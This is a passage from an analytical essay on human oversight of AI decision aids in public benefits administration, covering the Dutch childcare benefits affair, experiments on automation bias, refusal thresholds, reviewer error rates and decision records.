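Participants also described a lack of formal training and said some staff used ChatGPT secretly, sometimes with confidential case notes. Secret use undermines accountability even if the official checks the output carefully, because the decision record will not mention the tool and neither her manager nor a tribunal will know to ask about its output.

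In services for children with special educational needs, the interviewees described a mismatch between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to oversee it. They feared that individual plans would become alike. A parent who received a standard plan could reasonably ask whether anyone had thought about her child, and an official's signature on the plan would not show that anyone had.

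### What a public register cannot show

Official descriptions of a system often state that a person makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined one such description, of a tool called Avola, in a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. Avola applies the rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers on whether a person qualifies. Because it follows rules that people have written, its reasoning is in principle much easier to check than a learned model's.

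The researchers worked with eight people: four municipal staff who managed the tool or oversaw algorithms, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff, and two advisers from civil society organisations. None was a caseworker, so the study contains no first-hand account of using Avola.

One of the civil society advisers pointed out that the register stressed that caseworkers had the final say but could not show the conditions in which they made decisions. They might, for example, be short of time or have to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff. The study does not establish that caseworkers were under such pressure.

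The failure the researchers describe is also hypothetical. They imagine that Avola checks a person's details against an out-of-date database and wrongly advises that she does not qualify. The caseworker trusts the tool because it "implements the law", misses the error, and refuses the claim. A member of the ombudsman's staff had raised out-of-date data as a possible problem, but the researchers do not report that anyone lost benefits this way.

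They found more solid evidence in the city's own documents. The city had assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights, using a form that included a question about how it measured errors. The city answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a number, it could not show that errors were rare or that caseworkers caught them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

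A human check may achieve little when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for, as the Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits shows. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud or ordered them to repay large sums, and many fell into serious debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials should review by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could check the file for irregularities, but they could not judge whether the reason for the high score was a good one.

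In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the model that the tax administration used to select childcare benefit applications for review. It found that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who knew this might have objected. A reviewer who saw only the flagged file might have found a missing receipt and treated it as confirmation, even though an equally untidy file would have gone through if the model had not flagged it. The receipt really would have been missing, but that would not have explained why she was reviewing that family.

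The algorithm was only part of the affair. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated it, also blamed ministers, lawmakers and the administrative courts. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, which the courts long accepted, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire benefit. Even a well-informed reviewer could have done little to prevent this. The affair is strong evidence that unexplained flags can make review ineffective, but it does not show how much harm better-informed reviewers would have prevented.

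### Nominal oversight or workable oversight?

One reading of this evidence is that human oversight is mostly nominal. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than it is. The phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when she can intervene, or whether intervening has any effect. Spatola similarly warns of oversight that becomes "procedural theater". Oversight by the Dutch reviewers and the London police officers fits this description well.

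Oversight may instead work in some conditions and fail in others. The Allegheny screeners, who had information the tool lacked and experience working without it, caught many of its underestimates. The bird-spotters and the AI did better together than either could alone. Even Green considers it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design, although he doubts that design could remove all the flaws.

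The second reading fits the evidence better, because the first cannot explain what the screeners did, but it is not very reassuring. The screeners were helped by knowing the original material, having time to look at it, and having practice in deciding on their own. An office that introduces AI to save time gives up these conditions, so it cannot cite Allegheny County as proof that its own officials exercise judgment.

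An agency also cannot prove that its officials exercise their own judgment by counting how often they disagree with the system. Suppose three offices each decide 1,000 claims using a system that gets 50 of them wrong.

| Office | Times officials overrule the system | System errors corrected | New errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 3 | 47 | 94 |
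| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Officials in offices A and B disagree with the system at the same rate, but claimants in B would be better off if nobody checked it. Officials in B may be exercising their own judgment, but badly. The figures don't show whether officials in C approve everything unread or read each file and miss the errors.

To fill in a table like this, an office must know which decisions were wrong. Successful appeals would reveal some of them, but not the claims that officials wrongly paid or the wrongful refusals that people accepted because the letter sounded convincing.

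## How should the work be divided between official and system?

The office has to divide the work between two officials as well as between people and software. Someone more senior than the caseworker has to compare results across many files to find the mistakes that appeals miss. That person also has to decide which errors the office will tolerate and make sure caseworkers have time to disagree with the system.

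### The caseworker and the senior official

Suppose a department runs a hardship grant for people whose regular income is below £1,200 a month. An AI system reads each claim, estimates the probability that the claimant is ineligible, and recommends whether to pay it. A caseworker decides the claim. A senior official chose the system and approved its settings, and also sets the caseworker's targets. Someone who is refused could have questions for both the caseworker and the senior official.

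| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Did anyone open my payslips? | The caseworker |
| Why did you count February's back pay as income? | The caseworker |
| How sure must the office be before it refuses? | The senior official |
| Why did the caseworker have only eleven minutes for my claim? | The senior official |
| Why did the office keep using the system after staff reported errors? | The senior official |

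Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation more than it removes it. Here, caseworkers used to decide for themselves how much doubt was too much, and now one setting influences thousands of claims. The person who chose the setting has gained power and should answer for it.

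In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar split, with organisations explicitly assigning oversight to trained people in at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs, another monitors results over time and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces the law and the contract. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A caseworker in that position ends up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

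*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) gives an example that resembles the Arkansas case. If a system regularly allots too little home care to people with cerebral palsy, someone with more authority than the front-line staff should correct the system, so that staff don't have to correct one case after another.

The two officials also need to know about each other's choices. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that a strategic decision-maker has no control over the values a service pursues if caseworkers may do as they like. Even if caseworkers may change only a small share of the recommendations, she can choose the wrong algorithm if she ignores which ones they will change. Caseworkers, in turn, need to know the service's aims. An employment service might aim to get as many people as possible into work, or it might also aim to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications.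 Even a caseworker who could predict perfectly who would find a job could not choose the right people for a training course without knowing the service's aims.

### How much worse is a wrongful refusal?

For the hardship grant, the senior official's most important choice is how to weigh the two possible errors. Suppose she judges that wrongly refusing an eligible person is four times as bad as wrongly paying an ineligible one. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant is ineligible. A refusal does harm only if the claimant is eligible, and a payment does harm only if the claimant is not:

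Expected harm of refusing = 4 × (1 − *p*)

Expected harm of paying = 1 × *p*

Refusing does less harm when 4 × (1 − *p*) is smaller than *p*. That means 4 is smaller than 5*p*, so *p* must be above 80 per cent.

The threshold is 80 per cent because paying and refusing do equal harm on average at that point. Of five claims that are each 80 per cent likely to be ineligible, on average four are ineligible and one is eligible. Paying all five makes four wrongful payments, with a total harm of 4. Refusing all five makes one wrongful refusal, which also counts as 4. If a wrongful refusal is *r* times as harmful as a wrongful payment, the threshold is *r* / (*r* + 1), so a ratio of one gives 50 per cent and a ratio of nine gives 90 per cent.

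The model's parameters do not determine that the ratio should be four, so the senior official can defend that choice without understanding them. She might say that someone wrongly refused may miss the rent and never appeal, while a wrongful payment costs the public a fixed sum that the office can sometimes recover. A critic might reply that each wrongful payment leaves less for other people in hardship, and prefer a ratio of two, which would lower the threshold to about 67 per cent. Parliament and the press can follow that argument without technical help.

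The official does need to know whether the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the office investigates 100 claims that the system rated at just over 80 per cent and finds that only 60 of the claimants were ineligible. Refusing all 100 would have wronged 40 people, for a total harm of 160, while paying them all would have caused a harm of 60. To discover such an error by counting outcomes, the office would have to check the claims thoroughly enough to know who was eligible.

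The law may leave the senior official less freedom than this. If a statute requires officials to decide what is more likely than not, it in effect sets the ratio at one, and a department cannot change that with an internal instruction. The office that refused Ms Reed pays when the evidence is evenly balanced, so its ratio is barely above one. A department bound by such a statute could still set a higher threshold for the system to recommend a refusal, but its caseworkers would have to apply the statutory test.

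A caseworker should also not treat the system's figure as her own. After reading the payslips, she may have information that the system lacks, and she should then apply the threshold to her own level of confidence. She also needs some freedom to depart from the ratio, for example when a refusal would lead to the applicant's eviction that week.

### What the caseworker needs

Several features would help a caseworker form her own view and help the office find out whether she has, though some are better supported than others.

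| Feature | Purpose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Access to source documents | She can find what a summary got wrong or left out | Field evidence from Allegheny County, but no controlled test |
| A first judgment before she sees the recommendation | The office can tell what she thought without it | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Time to disagree | She can read the file when something looks wrong | Experiments on time pressure |
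| Authority to disagree | She can act on what she finds | Proposal |
| Equal scrutiny of agreement and disagreement | Agreeing is no longer the easier option | Proposal |
| Sampled re-decision | The office finds errors that nobody appealed | Proposal |
| Escalation | A second official examines doubtful claims | Indirect, from reanalysed experiments |
| Power to suspend the system | A fault stops affecting new claims | Proposal |

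In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved their estimates towards an AI system's. The effect appeared to be stronger when they were under time pressure.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers should know they have the authority to override the system, practise on cases it is known to have got wrong, and face no career penalty for overriding it. A target for closed claims would undermine the protection from career penalties, even if the office's policy guarantees it.

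Equal scrutiny means that the office asks the caseworker for the same explanation, such as two sentences, whether she accepts or rejects a recommendation. This may only produce more stock phrases, and none of these experiments tested it. But it removes an obvious reason to agree and adds little work.

### Judging the file first

RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia, assesses the risk that prisoners will reoffend. An official sees its assessment, then confirms or modifies it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time. An official who always sees the assessment first never has to give a judgment made without it.

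Agudo and colleagues tested the opposite order. They asked 150 members of the public to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the third. In that case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the system's assessment were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged afterwards. In the other two cases, where the system was right, seeing its assessment first helped. Of those who saw it first, 63 per cent got both cases right, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged first.

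Those who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could respond to it. Only 43 per cent of them then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the other group. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright; more often they chose a "medium" probability of guilt. So a first judgment can be lost within minutes unless someone has written it down.

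*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which people looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some saw an AI suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these three requirements reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. The requirements did not improve overall accuracy, and where the AI was wrong, people with no AI help did better than either group.

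Experts may instead ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with AI help. Those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were less influenced by it, and changed their minds only 5 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they did better than the other radiologists when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises other research in which experts who decided first made less use of an AI system that was more accurate than they were.

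These results give an office little reason to expect better decisions just from having officials judge a case before they see the system's output. The stronger reason for doing so is accountability, because the first judgment is evidence of what the official thought at the time and reveals disagreements with the system that would otherwise stay hidden.

An office could send those disagreements to a second official. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake reviews. One person's unaided judgment stood if it matched the AI's, and otherwise a second person's unaided judgment decided the case. On average, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice.

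Much of the gain came from overcoming people's reluctance to change their minds. When correct AI advice contradicted someone's first view, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such disagreements. The method has two drawbacks for a public office. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. It also did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, partly because nobody looks again when a person and the AI make the same mistake. A benefits office that adopted it would still have to check some of the claims on which the official and the AI agreed, and whoever settled a disagreement would need the legal power to decide the claim.

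### When checking makes things worse

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations on the hardship grant, of which 80 are wrong and 920 are sound. A caseworker reviews them all. She corrects 25 per cent of the errors, which is 20, and leaves 60. She also overturns 3 per cent of the sound recommendations, which adds about 28 new errors. The office ends up with about 88 wrong decisions, eight more than if it had followed the system every time.

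A colleague overturns sound recommendations at the same rate but corrects 60 per cent of the errors. He corrects 48, leaves 32 and adds about 28, so the office has about 60 wrong decisions. Reviewing breaks even when the errors corrected equal the errors added. If *c* is the share of errors that a reviewer corrects:

80 × *c* = 920 × 0.03 = 27.6

*c* = 27.6 / 80 = 0.345, or about 35 per cent

A more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who corrected all 20 but overturned 3 per cent of the other 980 would add about 29 errors, leaving the office with more errors than if it had followed every recommendation. An office that buys a better system therefore needs caseworkers who rarely overturn sound advice. This is hard, because people do override accurate outputs, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*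 (2024) attributes this to distrust of the system or too much confidence in their own abilities.

Real rates can be much worse than 3 per cent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted 61 per cent of its wrong suggestions and rejected 23 per cent of its right ones. The AI was wrong on most of these questions, which makes them unlike routine claims, but offices often plan to send people the cases that are hardest for the system.

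Counting all errors equally also ignores the senior official's decision to treat a wrongful refusal as four times as harmful as a wrongful payment. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations were to refuse. Following them would cause 80 wrongful refusals, for a harm of 320. The first caseworker would leave 60 wrongful refusals and add about 28 wrongful payments, for a harm of about 268. She would make more mistakes than the system but do less harm, and the break-even rate would fall to about 9 per cent.

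If all 1,000 recommendations were to pay, the same caseworker would leave 60 wrongful payments in place and add about 28 wrongful refusals. The harm would be about 170, compared with 80 if she had accepted every recommendation. At these rates, the office should spend most of its reviewing time on refusals.

### Deciding a sample again

To do these calculations, the office needs to know how often its caseworkers correct the system's errors and how often they introduce new ones. One way to find out is to draw a random sample of claims each month and have a second official decide each one from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the two officials disagree, a third can examine the claim and say which was right. The sample must include claims on which the caseworker agreed with the system, because an error she missed looks the same as a correct agreement.

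A small sample will not be enough to measure how often caseworkers catch errors. If 8 per cent of recommendations are wrong, 100 claims will contain about eight errors, too few to distinguish a group of caseworkers who catch a quarter of them from a group who catch half. A sample of 400 claims would contain about 32 errors, enough to distinguish a group who catch 25 per cent from a group who catch 60 per cent. A small office might need a year to collect a sample that size, and even a large one would learn more about its caseworkers as a group than about any one of them. When a claim depends on judgment, two officials may also disagree without either being wrong.

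The senior official should decide in advance which results would make her suspend the system. She also needs a way to keep paying people while it is off. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to return quickly to a process without AI, and that agencies consider presuming claims to be valid when a lack of oversight would delay them. That presumption would suit the hardship grant, since the department already treats a wrongful refusal as much worse than a wrongful payment, but it would be harder to defend for a firearms licence.

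### A decision record

The caseworker can answer for her decision later only if the file shows what she did. The record below covers one claim for the hardship grant, from Mr Lowe, who normally earns £980 a month.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is Mr Lowe's regular income below £1,200 a month? |
| Decision-maker | R. Doyle, caseworker, who may pay or refuse without approval |
| Documents opened | Claim form, bank statement, three payslips |
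| First judgment, saved before the recommendation appeared | Pay. February's pay was £1,460, but the payslip shows that £480 of it was arrears |
| System and version | Grant assistant, version 4.2 |
| Material given to the system | Claim form and bank statement |
| System's advice | Refuse. Probability of ineligibility 86 per cent. Main factor given: February income |
| Value instruction | Refuse only if more than 80 per cent sure. Set by the head of grants on 1 March |
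| Effect of the advice | Doyle reread the February payslip and kept to her first judgment |
| Decision and reasons | Pay. Regular income is £980 a month, because the arrears will not recur |
| Time spent | 22 minutes |
| Escalation | Reported to the head of grants: the system may be counting arrears as regular income |
| Later check | Drawn for re-decision. The second official also decided to pay |

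The record shows that Doyle had the payslips, which nobody had given the system. It also alerts the head of grants, who can fix the problem. If other caseworkers report the same problem, the head of grants can run old claims through the system with the arrears removed, and stop it from recommending refusals in such cases until it works properly. Doyle would have filled in the same fields if she had agreed with the system and refused the claim.

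The entry on how the advice affected Doyle is the least reliable, because she may not know what influenced her. A reader can partly check it against her first judgment, which the software saved before she saw the recommendation. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study of Dutch subsidies in which the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. A record without the first judgment would also leave that out.

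Detailed records can also discourage independence. Goldsmith and Yang describe how Brazil's environmental military police adopted digital tools that let commanders follow and evaluate officers' work on dashboards. They warn that closer monitoring can reduce officers' trust in the technology, especially if they see it as a means of control. A caseworker who expects her manager to hold every departure from the system's advice against her will probably follow that advice more often. The office could limit this by using the records to test the system and to answer claimants, and by requiring managers to read the whole file before criticising a decision.

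### The 2025 recommendations on benefits systems

*Rethinking the Loop* is the most detailed set of recommendations on benefits. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit organisation, published it with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight cuts to benefits made with technology. It draws on a workshop with advocates, government officials, legal and technical experts, and people who receive benefits. For decisions in which AI plays a part, it recommends that agencies:

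- document who is responsible for each decision, and whether staff may overrule the system completely or only adjust its result by a certain margin;
- show staff the original data, the factors behind the system's output, its level of confidence and its known faults;
- give staff enough time to evaluate the output, and do not reward them for speed;
- try out different ways of ordering the information, including letting staff judge before they see the AI's advice;
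- track when staff overrule the system, and investigate if they suddenly do so less often;
- avoid describing the system as if it were a person, which can lead staff to overvalue its output.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want claimants, as well as caseworkers and senior officials, to have a part in oversight. When a system matches records from different databases, for example, the claimant is most likely to notice that a record belongs to someone else. They want agencies to involve claimants before deciding to buy a system, and to give them at least the formal power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. They also say agencies should pay claimants for this work without counting the money against their benefits.

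Many of these recommendations are untested, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban largely acknowledge. They say that existing research does not establish which kinds of oversight work for benefits, or what training staff need. They are too confident in one place, where they cite Green to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes. Green argued nearly the opposite, though they do discuss his criticisms later. Their advice to investigate when staff suddenly overrule the system less often is sensible, but the change could mean either that staff have stopped checking or that the system has improved, and re-deciding a sample of cases would help to show which.

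### Does this use up the time saved?

An office that bought the system to save time can still save some with these arrangements in place. Suppose a claim takes 40 minutes without AI and 25 with it, because the system finds documents and does sums while the caseworker still reads the main evidence. Writing the record takes three minutes. Re-deciding one claim in twenty at 40 minutes each adds an average of two minutes per claim, and sending one in ten to a second official for 20 minutes adds another two. That leaves eight of the 15 minutes saved.

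The result depends heavily on how often claims go to a second official. If the caseworker and the system disagreed as often as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, and a second official spent 20 minutes on each disagreement, escalation alone would take an average of four to ten minutes per claim. At ten minutes, almost none of the savings would be left. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that oversight will probably offset the hoped-for savings, and tell agencies to estimate its cost before they adopt a system.

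Offices can reduce the burden of checking while keeping the checks that matter most. They can send on only the disagreements that would lead to a refusal, and take a smaller sample of low-value claims. They can also give the system routine work that is easy to verify. Goldsmith and Yang report that in the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine parts of eligibility assessment so that caseworkers could spend more time with clients. In Malmö, similar tools allowed more frequent follow-up meetings.

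In some offices the arrangements will still take up all the staff time the system saves. The system might be worth keeping if claimants get more correct decisions, but the department could no longer justify it as a way to save time. If the system can save time only by having caseworkers skip the evidence, they will not be able to answer for the decisions they sign.

### Decisions to keep away from AI

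The more basic objection is that no arrangement of reviewers makes AI suitable for every decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one if it doesn't. They doubt that AI can judge whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive the government. They are especially concerned about disabled people, who are often poorly represented in the data behind such systems.

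This is difficult partly because an office may never learn the right answer. It can usually find out what Mr Lowe earned, and so how often the system was wrong about income, but it can seldom find out what he meant when he left a box blank. Without reliable answers, the office cannot check whether an 80 per cent probability of dishonesty is accurate, or whether its caseworkers correct more errors than they add. The senior official could still choose a ratio, but she would have no reliable figure to apply it to.

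A score can also change what officials try to achieve. Goldsmith and Yang cite research on Swiss employment services, where scores predicting how easily people would find work nudged caseworkers towards clients who were easier to place, at the expense of those who needed more help. Making a first judgment and keeping a careful record would not prevent this, because each choice might look reasonable on its own.

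Officials working without AI also misjudge need and honesty, but a claimant can ask an official why she thought he was lying and dispute her answer. For the hardship grant, the department could reasonably let the system add up payslips and flag missing documents. It would leave any question about a claimant's honesty to a caseworker who has read his file and heard his explanation.
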